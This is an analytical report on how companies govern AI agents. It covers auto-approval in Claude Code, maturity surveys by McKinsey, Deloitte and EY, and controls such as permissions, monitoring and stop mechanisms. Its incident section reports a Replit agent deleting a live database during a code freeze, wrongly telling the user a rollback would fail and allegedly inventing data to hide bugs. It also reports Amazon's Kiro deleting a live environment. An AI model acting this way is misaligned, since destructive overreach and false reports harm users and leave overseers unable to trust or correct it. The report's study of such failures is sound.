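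People may not notice how much they rely on an agent, even when they take an active part in the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced data analysts work with an agent on a task with several decisions. Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent. Following the agent was not a mistake, but a survey of these analysts would probably have underestimated how much they relied on it.

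### The new default

After finding that users approved nearly every request, Anthropic stopped asking most of them for approval. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started with automatic approval, with built-in checks meant to block harmful actions. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists automatic approval as the starting setting in recent versions of Claude Code for the terminal and the code editor VS Code, on every plan.

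Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the checks are at least as safe as human approval. In the experiment, the checks blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The gap is so large that the checks probably catch more than a tired reviewer, although the testers may have been less careful than developers usually are because they had no project of their own to lose. The comparison also needs the share of harmless commands blocked, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. In the announcement, Anthropic reports only that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action.

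Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose the approval mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so automatic approval could still be worse overall if a larger share of its sessions were flagged. For example, if the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, they would find about six harmful sessions in the first group and seven in the second.

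Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers can leave it running for longer. It did bring in outside testers, including the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But it compared its automatic checks with its existing approval system. Users' willingness to reject plans suggests that people might review requests better if they received fewer, more informative ones. Comparing the automatic checks with that kind of approval system would be a harder test.

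The new default also makes usage data a weaker indication of trust. Of 100 users, 25 might always choose automatic approval, 15 might always choose manual approval, and 60 might keep the default. Before August, 25 would have used automatic approval, and afterwards 85 would, even if nobody trusted the agent more. Of the 60 who keep the default, some may trust the agent, some may trust the checks, and others may never have opened the settings. The number of people who switch back to approving actions themselves would now be a better indication of trust.

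## How mature governance is: Deloitte's and McKinsey's scores

Statement C, that governance lags behind deployment, rests mainly on surveys in which organisations grade their own controls. The most quoted result comes from the consulting and accounting firm Deloitte, whose *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% expect to be using agents at least moderately within two years. McKinsey scores organisations on a four-level scale and puts about 30% at the third level or higher for governing agents. Both figures are low, but McKinsey's average score is rising, and neither firm has published the share of agent-using organisations that lack mature governance.

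### How a maturity model works

A maturity model divides a subject into areas and describes a series of levels, each with requirements that an organisation must meet. Comparing the organisation with those requirements produces a level or a score.

The model in McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers "responsible AI", meaning the practices that keep AI systems safe, fair and working as intended. Its five areas are strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for agents. McKinsey runs the survey with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), whose *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) explains the levels. The right-hand column of the table shows what each level might look like at the firm with the invoice agent.

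| Level | What the organisation has | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has developed basic practices | A written rule that agents may not pay new suppliers |
| 2 | It is integrating them into its work | The accounts office follows the rule, but other departments don't yet |
| 3 | It has all the necessary practices in place | Every agent has an owner, a spending limit, a log and an off switch |
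| 4 | It fully operates a comprehensive, proactive programme | The firm also rehearses failures and tightens limits before anything goes wrong |

How a maturity model combines scores from different areas can matter as much as its levels. Suppose the firm scores 3 for risk management, 3 for data and technology, 2 for strategy, 2 for governance and 1 for agents. Its average is 2.2, close to the average in McKinsey's survey. If the weakest area set the level, the firm would be at Level 1. *The CASE Framework* falls between these two methods. It gives the weakest area most of the weight because strength in one area can't make up for a failure in another. For example, good data won't prevent an agent with no spending limit from overspending. McKinsey's separate result for agents is therefore more relevant to statement C than its overall average.

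### McKinsey's rising average

In December 2025 and January 2026, McKinsey surveyed people at about 500 organisations who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or had expertise in them. The average maturity score was 2.3, up from 2.0 in the previous survey. About 30% of organisations reached Level 3 or higher in governing agents, and about the same share did so in strategy and in general governance. By their own account, roughly 70% still lacked some of the practices they needed to govern agents.

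According to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, the previous survey was larger, with more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, and its model had four areas, none of them about agents. The newer survey's smaller sample is not a serious problem, because chance would rarely move the average by more than about 0.1, even if individual scores varied widely. Organisations scored poorly on the new area, which probably made the rise look smaller than it was. If the overall score is a simple average of the areas, the other four must have risen by more than 0.3 on average.

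Scores went up in every region, so a change in where respondents came from does not explain the rise either. Nobody in China took part.

| Region | Previous survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Europe | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Latin America | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| North America | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The North American figures are the least certain. McKinsey's article on the previous survey gave the United States a score of 2.4, but Stanford HAI now gives North America 2.1 for the same survey. If three-quarters of the North American respondents were in the United States, the others would have had to average 1.2 for both scores to be right. McKinsey may have recalculated the scores between the two publications.

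Other answers suggest that the improvement is real, though governance may still be behind deployment. The share of organisations with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, and the share in which no function was mainly responsible for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. In Deloitte's survey, 30% of respondents considered their organisation highly prepared for AI in risk and governance, up six percentage points from a year earlier.

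However, among organisations that had suffered an AI incident, the share describing their response as good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%. Only about 8% of organisations reported an incident, roughly 40 in the latest survey, so the fall is only a little larger than chance would usually produce. It still raises some doubt about McKinsey's scale, because the scale covers plans for responding to incidents. Respondents may have judged themselves more strictly, or they may have had more incidents to handle, since the share of these organisations reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

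### Differences by sector, spending and ownership

Technology, media and telecommunications companies and financial services firms lead McKinsey's ranking. Their lead was small in the previous survey, when both groups averaged 2.1 against an overall average of 2.0. In every region, organisations scored lower on governance and on controls for agents than on data and technology. This gap supports statement C better than a comparison between separate surveys would, because the same organisations gave all the scores. But it shows only that governance lags behind other preparations for AI, not that it lags behind the use of agents.

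Organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had significantly higher scores and were far more likely to report that AI had raised their operating profit by more than 5%. McKinsey presents this as a reason to invest, but spending partly reflects company size. Among companies with revenue of $30 billion or more, 41% expected to spend at least $25 million, while most companies with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. A very large company can have more lawyers, security staff and written procedures than a small one without being more careful with its agents. To separate the effect of spending from that of size, McKinsey would have to compare companies of similar size that spend different amounts.

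The survey also found an average of 2.6 where a specialised AI governance role, or an internal audit or ethics team, was responsible for AI governance. Where nobody was clearly responsible, the average was 1.8. State of AI's *AI Governance Has a Maturity Problem* (2026), a summary of the survey for businesses, concludes that "A named owner is worth 0.8 maturity points." But the 2.6 describes only the 22% of organisations with those particular owners. Most of the others had given the job to another function, such as information security. With 5% of organisations at 1.8, the remaining 73% must have averaged about 2.2:

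(100 × 2.3 − 22 × 2.6 − 5 × 1.8) ÷ 73 ≈ 2.2

Organisations with any kind of owner therefore averaged about 2.3, half a point more than those without one. Part of the gap may be circular, because having an owner probably counts towards the governance score. The group without an owner was also very small, at about 25 organisations.

### Deloitte's 21%

Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025, half in IT and half elsewhere in the business. Every organisation already had at least one AI system in daily use, so the results describe companies that are fairly advanced with AI.

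Deloitte prints the survey question beside most of its charts, but gives neither the question behind the 21% nor a definition of "mature". In a later article, Deloitte says about 80% of the organisations lack mature capabilities "such as" clear boundaries on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring and records of every action. Deloitte recommends the same three things in the original report but doesn't connect them to the survey question, so respondents may never have seen that list. Leaders could therefore have applied different standards, with one answering yes because the company had a committee and a policy, and another answering no because the company's monitoring missed a few agents.

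Deloitte's overview describes the 74% as the share of companies that "plan to deploy" agents within two years. But Deloitte asked organisations how much they used agents now and how much they expected to use them in two years, and 23% were already using them at least moderately. The fairest comparison is between use and governance on the same date, and those two shares are almost equal.

| | All industries | Financial services |
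|---|---|---|
| Have a mature model for governing agents | 21% | 23% |
| Use agents at least moderately today | 23% | 21% |
| Expect to do so within two years | 74% | 71% |

The right-hand column comes from Deloitte's *State of AI in the Financial Services Industry* (2026), which covers the 573 respondents in that sector. Mature governance was slightly more common among them than moderate use of agents, though the two-point difference could easily be chance. Deloitte still puts these results under a heading about agents scaling faster than the guardrails. This is a forecast that holds only if use grows as expected while governance grows much more slowly.

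Respondents may have been too optimistic about how fast use would grow. In the same survey, 25% said their organisation had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into regular operation, and 54% expected to reach that point within three to six months, so the share would have to double in half a year. Deployment has grown since the survey, as McKinsey's and KPMG's later figures show, but Deloitte's 21% predates most of that growth, and governance may have changed too.

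The 21% also appears in academic work, which can make it look independently confirmed. *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) attributes the same percentage to "industry surveys". *The CASE Framework* cites that paper for its statement that about one in five enterprises has mature governance. Both figures probably come from Deloitte's one unpublished question.

### Which organisations are in the gap

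The share of organisations that deploy agents without governing them well depends on how many of those deploying agents also have mature governance. Subtracting the share with mature governance from the share deploying agents would not give this figure, even with perfect data for the same date. Suppose 40 of every 100 organisations deploy agents and 21 have mature governance. The table shows three ways of combining these totals.

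| Of 100 organisations | All mature organisations deploy | No connection | No mature organisation deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, mature governance | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Deploy, no mature governance | 19 | 32 | 40 |
| Don't deploy, mature governance | 0 | 13 | 21 |
| Don't deploy, no mature governance | 60 | 47 | 39 |

In every column, 40 organisations deploy agents and 21 have mature governance, but the number deploying without mature governance ranges from 19 to 40. More than half of the deployers have mature governance in the first column. In the last column, none do, because the 21 organisations with mature governance don't deploy agents. That could happen if cautious companies wrote thorough rules and then decided against agents, while less cautious ones deployed them without any rules.

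Deloitte's own figures for 2025 leave an even wider range in relative terms. About 77% of companies used agents minimally or not at all, and 79% lacked mature governance for them. These could be mostly the same companies, since a company with hardly any agents has little reason to build mature governance for them. If the first group fell entirely within the second, only 2% of all companies would be using agents at least moderately without mature governance. If no company with mature governance used agents at least moderately, the figure would be 23%, which is all the companies that used them that much.

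Deloitte could settle this with a cross-tabulation, a table of one answer against another for the same respondents. It asked the same people about both subjects, so it could count how many of the roughly 740 whose companies used agents at least moderately also reported mature governance. If 600 did, most of the serious use would be under mature control, at least by the companies' own account. If only about 155 did, mature governance would be no more common among these users than among companies in general.

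Ideally the table would also separate agents by what they can do. Deloitte describes a financial company whose agents note the actions agreed in video meetings and draft reminders, and an airline whose agents rebook flights and reroute bags. The airline needs much stronger controls, but a count of companies gives both the same weight.

The nearest thing to such a table covers banks. Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026) surveyed 24 leaders at banks that regulators consider important to the financial system, followed by 111 senior technology, AI and data staff at large banks. Banks with stronger governance, measured by an index that includes policies, organisational structure, controls, skills and monitoring, had deployed AI more broadly. If agents follow the same pattern in other industries, fewer organisations would be deploying without mature governance than the 32 in the middle column of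 the table above. But this was a small study of AI in general, in an industry whose regulators expect governance to come with deployment.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The share of organisations that count as mature depends heavily on who designed the test.

| Share | Who was assessed | What counted as mature |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Infosys: companies using AI | Meeting the standards of Infosys's own index |
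| 21% | Deloitte: 3,235 leaders, 24 countries | A mature model for governing agents |
| About 30% | McKinsey: about 500 organisations | Level 3 or higher in governing agents |
| 61% | PwC: 310 US business leaders | The top two stages for responsible AI |

The highest figure, 61%, is from the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2025), which counted organisations that had built responsible AI into their main operations and decisions. The lowest, 2%, is from *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, by the IT services company Infosys. Deloitte and McKinsey asked about agents specifically, while PwC asked about AI generally, which organisations have had longer to learn to govern. That may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain the whole range.

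All four companies sell services that help organisations with AI, and a low score gives clients a reason to buy them. But PwC's 61% shows that companies with this interest don't always report poor results. Good results can also help a seller, because the minority of companies that are doing less well may worry about being left behind. The commercial interest is a better reason to ask for the survey questions than to assume that the scores are too low.

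Scores that organisations give themselves are more likely to be too high. McKinsey chose respondents with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so many were in effect rating their own work. Results can also depend heavily on who responds. In Tricentis's survey, executives were about twice as likely as testing and release staff to think their business very prepared to govern agents.

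Banks illustrate the difference between having controls and knowing that they work. They were the most likely of any sector to rate themselves highly mature, with 23.4% placing themselves at the highest level of trustworthy AI, according to The FR's *Banks navigate trust hurdles as AI investments grow*. But Grant Thornton's *Banking insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), an accounting firm's survey of 950 executives, found that banks were also the most likely to say their AI controls were untested. The two surveys reached different people, so the same banks may not have given both answers. Still, a bank could have a complete set of policies and a high score without knowing whether its controls would stop a faulty agent.

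Maturity models did not begin as opinion surveys. In the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, an assessment team rates an organisation from evidence the team collects. *AgentStripes* takes a similar approach to individual agents. It rates 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and separately records the strength of the evidence, from documentation up to independent testing. A strong safeguard that appears only in an agent's documentation can get little credit until someone has seen it work.

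The researchers tried this on 30 publicly available agents, using language models as judges. Seventeen agents earned one stripe out of a possible seven, one earned two, and the judges could not place the other 12 because they lacked the necessary files. Two stripes was the highest score possible in this test, because the judges had only code and documentation, and a higher score requires evidence from actual runs. *The CASE Framework* also reported low scores, placing all 35 public deployments it assessed in its lowest band. It relied on public sources, and companies seldom publish full details of their internal controls, so some of the 35 may be better governed than they appear.

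A score can be unreliable even when it requires evidence. In the *AgentStripes* study, 27 of 30 results stayed the same when the judges reassessed the same evidence, but only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw. Two executives who know different parts of the same company might disagree just as often about its maturity.

More fundamentally, maturity models that check only whether governance activities exist can give credit for a control that barely works. *The CASE Framework* criticises models of this kind. A company that requires a person to approve every risky command would do well on most questionnaires, and a score based on that rule would be the same however many dangerous commands employees refused. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, most testers let a clearly dangerous command through.

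Some maturity models also combine the quality of governance with the extent of use. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) describes maturity as progress from isolated tools to coordinated, autonomous systems of agents. A hospital at Level 2 has shared access controls and logs, while at Level 4 a central system sets priorities, coordinates agents and resolves conflicts between them. A hospital that deliberately keeps a few simple agents under close supervision may be very safe, but it would struggle to reach the top of this scale. Such a model would also make governance and deployment appear to rise together, because maturity is partly defined by more advanced deployment.

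Researchers have done little to check whether higher scores lead to fewer failures. Acharya's model has five levels and 12 areas, and links higher maturity to fewer incidents and fewer redundant or uncontrolled agents. But according to *AgentStripes*, its only validation was a simulation, and a simulation's results depend on its assumptions about how controls work. If a modeller assumes that better-governed companies catch more faulty agents, those companies will have fewer failures in the simulation, whatever happens in real companies.

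*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026), which presents a maturity model for AI tools that employees bring to work themselves, acknowledges this limitation. The researchers chose the values in their calculations and describe the model as "directional and parameterized rather than empirical". The trends stayed the same when they varied some of those values, so the conclusions don't depend on one exact setting, but this doesn't show that the model matches real organisations. They propose a further study that follows organisations as they move up the levels. For agents, such a study could have outside assessors score companies at the start, then count failures per thousand agent actions over the next year. It would need to compare companies whose agents do similar work, because a company with excellent controls may also let its agents attempt the riskiest tasks.

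## Which controls are missing, and what happened when agents failed

A company can earn a respectable maturity score and still have no way to stop a particular agent, so asking about specific controls is more useful. Five basic controls are a list of the agents in use, an identity and permissions for each, approval before consequential actions, monitoring, and a tested way to stop an agent.

Almost every large company has a written AI policy, but some lack the controls to enforce it. In September 2026, EY published a survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. The governance consultant Neely reports in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (2026) that 98% of these companies had a formal AI governance policy, yet 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Among the 91% using agents, 49% had not adapted their governance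 framework to them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

Some companies also ignore the policies they have. In the same survey, 47% of decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*). A single bypass would be enough for a respondent to answer yes, so the figure doesn't show that the practice is routine.

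Executives may not be the best judges of their own controls either. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to pick the appropriate controls for five AI risks, an average of 12% answered correctly. Among chief risk officers, who are responsible for managing risk, the average was 11%. EY decided which answers were correct, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the figures below, because nearly all of them come from people describing their own organisations.

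### Who asked, and what they sell

The firms behind these surveys sell remedies for the problems they report. EY audits companies, advises them on AI governance and sells assurance services. Its most encouraging September result was that 92% of organisations that put AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems. In December EY published a larger survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), run with the research firm Oxford Economics.

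AvePoint sells data-governance software, and its report *The State of AI 2026* (2026) recommends "agent management platforms" to address its findings. Osterman Research surveyed 750 people for the report, all responsible for information management, data security or AI. Deloitte, which surveys chief financial officers every quarter, also advises companies on controlling their spending.

The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026) names no sponsor in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, but the only outside comment on the results is from the chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI projects.

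| Control | Nearest survey figure | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| A list of agents in use | 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents | EY, September 2026 |
| An identity and permissions for each | 87% have policies limiting what agents may do | EY, 2025 |
| Approval before consequential actions | 55% added human checks in the past year | AvePoint |
| Monitoring | 52% oversee most or all agents in real time | EY, December 2026 |
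| A way to stop an agent | 65% can halt one or revoke its access immediately | EY, December 2026 |

Only the last two rows come close to measuring the control itself.

### A list of agents, and an identity for each

A list of agents records what each one does and who is responsible for it. The other four controls depend on this list, because nobody can limit, watch or stop an agent they don't know about. Suppose an employee builds an agent that emails customers from a shared account, and then leaves the company. The agent keeps sending emails, and when a customer complains, nobody knows there is an agent to switch off.

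In EY's 2025 survey, two-thirds of companies let employees build or deploy agents themselves in some form, and 60% of those had a formal, organisation-wide policy for it. About 27% of all companies surveyed therefore allowed it without such a policy. In AvePoint's survey, 21% of respondents didn't know whether anyone was using unapproved tools to create agents.

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives run without formal approval or oversight. I would treat that number as a rough guess, because it covers all kinds of AI, not just agents, and relies on technology leaders' estimates of how many projects have escaped their attention.

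An agent's identity is its own account, and the account's permissions determine which systems the agent can read or change. An agent without its own identity usually uses the account of whoever started it. It can then do anything that person can do, and the logs may not show which of them did it.

The 87% in the table, which Outsourcing Today reports from EY's 2025 survey, refers to policies that "ringfence" what agents may do. Such a policy could be a sentence in a handbook or an instruction telling the agent not to touch the payroll. A permission works differently, because the payroll system refuses the request whatever the agent decides. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing and AI agents, recommends setting security limits outside the agent. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports AWS's warning that agents "can misinterpret or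 work around embedded rules."

In Vanson Bourne's survey, 25% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. That answer combines three problems, so the share that had lost track of permissions could be much smaller.

### Approval, monitoring and a way to stop

Without human approval, a mistaken payment or deletion takes effect before anyone sees it. AvePoint found that the most common response to security concerns was to add human checks on agents, which 55% of organisations had done in the previous 12 months. Some of the other 45% presumably had such checks already.

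In EY's September survey, 85% of companies using agents said that some of their systems worked without real-time human involvement. In the December survey, EconoTimes reports, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. The 19% is more of a concern than the 85%, because a signed contract is hard to undo, whereas agents working without real-time involvement may be doing routine tasks that don't need approval each time, such as sorting incoming mail.

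Vanson Bourne's figures on the same subject are hard to interpret. Between 54% and 59% of respondents, depending on the type of AI, said the systems their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The types included chatbots, predictive analytics and robotic process automation, software that repeats clerical steps according to fixed rules. Robotic process automation is meant to run without review, so its figure should be far higher than the others, but it was 56%, the same as for predictive analytics. Respondents may have been giving a general impression of AI at their company rather than describing particular systems.

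Monitoring can catch what approval misses, including dangerous requests that people approve out of habit, as in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code. A log lets someone reconstruct a failure afterwards, while real-time monitoring might reveal that an agent has sent 400 refunds in an hour instead of the usual 20. Without either, the organisation learns about the problem from customers or its bank. In EY's December survey, 52% of organisations had real-time oversight of most or all of their agents. A year earlier, 80% of companies in EY's 2025 survey said they had procedures for escalating unexpected behaviour by an agent. If both figures are about right, many organisations have escalation procedures but don't monitor most of their agents in real time.

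The last control is a way to stop an agent, by shutting it down or revoking its access. This needs testing because stopping an agent has to leave other systems usable. If an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and someone stops it after 400, the company needs to know which records are where.

EY found that 65% of organisations could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. But according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use whose costs exceeded approved limits.

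Both can be true, because switching off one known agent may take a single click, while pausing AI to control costs means finding which of many systems is overspending and perhaps persuading a department to give it up. Finance chiefs may also not know what their engineers could do in an emergency. The delay still matters, because if 20 agents get stuck in a loop and each runs up £50 an hour, they will cost £72,000 over three days. A spending cap of £500 per agent would stop them all after ten hours, at a total cost of £10,000, without anyone having to decide.

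### Why managers want approval to be both faster and more effective

In Vanson Bourne's survey, 87% of respondents said their company needed to authorise AI initiatives faster to stay competitive. Of those, 91% also said the company's approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI needed to be more effective, so about 79% of all respondents said both.

Faster approval doesn't have to mean weaker control. A slow process can still be ineffective, and the delay itself can weaken control. AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations and found that some still used review processes designed for six-month IT projects. Markovic reports that some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. The company then doesn't know what those teams are running, even though its procedure is strict.

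Suppose a committee receives 40 requests a month and reviews each for 15 minutes, which takes ten hours. Thirty requests are for agents that only read documents, and ten are for agents that can spend money. If the committee automatically approves the first 30, within fixed limits, it can review each of the other ten for an hour. Most teams then get an immediate answer, and the risky agents get four times as much scrutiny in the same ten hours. The Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts AI projects in a similar way. It asks whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The combination of answers determines the project's risk level and controls.

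Pogorelec infers that the people pressing for quicker sign-off "do not trust the sign-off". That may be true of some, but a manager could also call the process ineffective because it takes too long. Both statements are also easy to agree with, because few managers would say that their company's controls need no improvement, and the mention of competitiveness makes it harder to argue against speed.

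Pogorelec also reports that 87% of all respondents wanted better approval and control. If that figure is right, about 60% of those who did not want faster authorisation wanted more effective control, compared with 91% of those who did:

(87 − 79) ÷ 13 ≈ 60%

The demands for speed and control therefore went together, perhaps because a badly working process was frustrating people, or because some respondents may have agreed with everything.

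Two other surveys reported in EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) fit the first explanation. In IBM's survey, 77% of technology executives said AI adoption was outpacing governance. In OneTrust's, 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one initiative. Both companies sell AI governance software, and a single affected initiative was enough to count towards OneTrust's 96%.

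### Replit: an agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app for a database of business contacts with the coding agent of Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing what they want. He had worked with the agent for nine days and had told it to "freeze" the code, meaning to make no more changes, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. When he came back, the agent had erased the database. On 18 July he posted on X that it had done so "during a code freeze and shutdown" (SFist, 2025).

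The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. LatestLY reproduces a later post in which he wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, while other reports credit Replit, but they all agree that he got it back.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and did not blame the customer. Developers normally work on a separate copy of the database, but Replit's agent could also change the live data.

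The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, so the agent could still delete the database. The missing control was therefore a limit on the agent's permissions. Requiring approval before deletions would also have helped, if Lemkin had read the request. Monitoring could only have helped him discover the loss sooner. The loss was temporary because there was a backup, which is not among the five controls but matters just as much when they fail.

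Replit's changes addressed these weaknesses. Masad announced that the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases and was working on staging environments, where developers can test a release before it goes live. Fortune also mentions improvements to rollback and a planning-only mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it would have protected Lemkin's data whatever caused the agent's mistake.

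That reason remains unclear. When Lemkin asked the agent to explain, it replied that it "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. News reports repeated this widely, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is more generated text, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had invented data and reports to hide bugs, according to NDTV. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

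The Stack called the affair a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for so readily accepting the agent's statement about the rollback. The criticism is fair as far as the lasting damage goes, but Replit's own chief executive agreed that its agent should never have been able to reach the live data.

### Amazon: a disruption that the company blames on a person

AWS also had a disruption in December 2025. The company and the Financial Times disagree about the cause, though less than their public argument suggests. In February 2026 the newspaper's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* described a 13-hour interruption to a system customers use to examine the cost of AWS services. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".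 An environment is the servers, settings and data that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding one is a common way to clear a fault in a test system, but in a live system it takes the service offline until the rebuild finishes.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them. Engineers normally need a second person's approval for such changes, but did not in this case.

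Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

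| | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro was involved | Yes | Yes, by "coincidence" |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Yes | Not addressed in its rebuttal |
| Permissions were too broad | The agent had its operator's permissions | The engineer's role was misconfigured |
| Who was at fault | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | The user, not the AI |

The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon denies that the incident affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. Too little is public to say which control was missing.

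Both sides describe the same missing control in the December event. Someone or something had permission to delete a live system and shouldn't have had it. If the Financial Times' sources are right, the outage involved both "user error" and "AI error", because a person set the permissions wrongly and the agent then made a poor choice. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the outage.

Amazon's best argument is that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool" or with a change made by hand. An engineer with the same permissions could indeed have deleted the environment, but the agent may still have made a difference, because an engineer might have thought of the customers and looked for a less disruptive fix. To find out whether it did, Amazon would have to compare how often people and agents with the same permissions cause disruptions when doing similar work. It told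 the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but gave no figures.

Amazon sells Kiro, so a fault in the engineer's settings is much less damaging to it than a fault in the agent. The newspaper's sources had their own opinions too, and some employees were sceptical of the company's enthusiasm for AI tools. Amazon's later actions are easier to interpret than either side's account of who was to blame. The company introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so a colleague now has to approve that access whether or not the person intends to use an agent.

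### How often agents fail

The Replit and Amazon cases show how a missing control turns an error into damage. In both, an agent appears to have taken a drastic step that would have been harmless in a test system, and excessive permissions let it do so in a live one. Two cases can't show how often this happens, because the rate depends on how many companies let agents change live systems. Two failures among 100 such companies would be alarming, but two among 100,000 would be an excellent record. Public reports also leave out the times when permissions stopped an agent from deleting a database. These two failures became public for unusual reasons, one because the customer posted about it on X and the other because the company was Amazon.

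Surveys of incidents don't settle the question either, because their results depend on what counts as one.

| Share with an incident | Survey | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 8% | McKinsey | An AI incident |
| 36% | EY, September 2026 | An AI incident with material negative effects |
| 88% | AvePoint | At least one security breach due to agents |
| 99% | EY, December 2026 | At least one agent problem or near miss that needed intervention |

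EY's 99% includes near misses, and EY did not ask how severe the problems were. An agent that filed a document in the wrong folder could count. AvePoint's 88% is harder to believe if "breach" has its usual meaning of unauthorised access to data. Elsewhere in its report, the company uses the milder term "security incident".

AvePoint also suggests that confidence may be a warning sign, because many organisations that were confident of preventing unauthorised access had suffered it through AI. However, 62% of extremely confident respondents had experienced such an incident, against 72% of very confident ones, which is slight evidence against that suggestion. Without the figure for respondents who lacked confidence, we cannot tell whether confident organisations did worse than others.

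EY's December survey addresses more directly whether controls reduce harm. In it, 6% of organisations said they had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", which means monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents. The figure is low partly because the definition combines several requirements. If a framework had five requirements, and 57% of organisations met each one independently of the others, only 6% would meet them all.

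Among organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of those with the full chain said they had prevented every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the others. The smaller group had about 105 organisations, so chance would not usually produce a gap of 15 points. The real gap might be larger, because an organisation with poor monitoring may not notice every incorrect action that gets through. It might also be smaller, because EY asked the same executives about both their controls and the results, and those who overstate their controls would probably overstate the results too.

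The survey also bears on statement D, that weak governance explains the fall in trust. Of the organisations with the full chain, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the shares were 46% and 24%. This is the pattern we would expect if D were true, and it concerns specific, consequential tasks rather than trust in general. However, a company that has decided to let agents make payments has good reason to build strong controls first, so willingness may have led to governance. EY surveyed each organisation only once, so both explanations remain possible.

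## Why trust might fall as use spreads

Several surveys found that trust in agents, or in AI generally, fell while deployment was rising. Statement D, which blames weak governance, is one of at least five possible explanations:

- People expected too much of agents, and experience corrected them.
- Weak governance let agents do damage, and the damage reduced trust.
- Agents now do far more, so a question about trusting them concerns a larger delegation.
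- Trust in AI as a whole is falling, and trust in agents is falling with it.
- The surveys changed whom they asked or how they put the question.

More than one of these explanations may be true, and their importance may vary between surveys. But they make different predictions, some of which can be tested with existing data.

### Experience corrects inflated expectations

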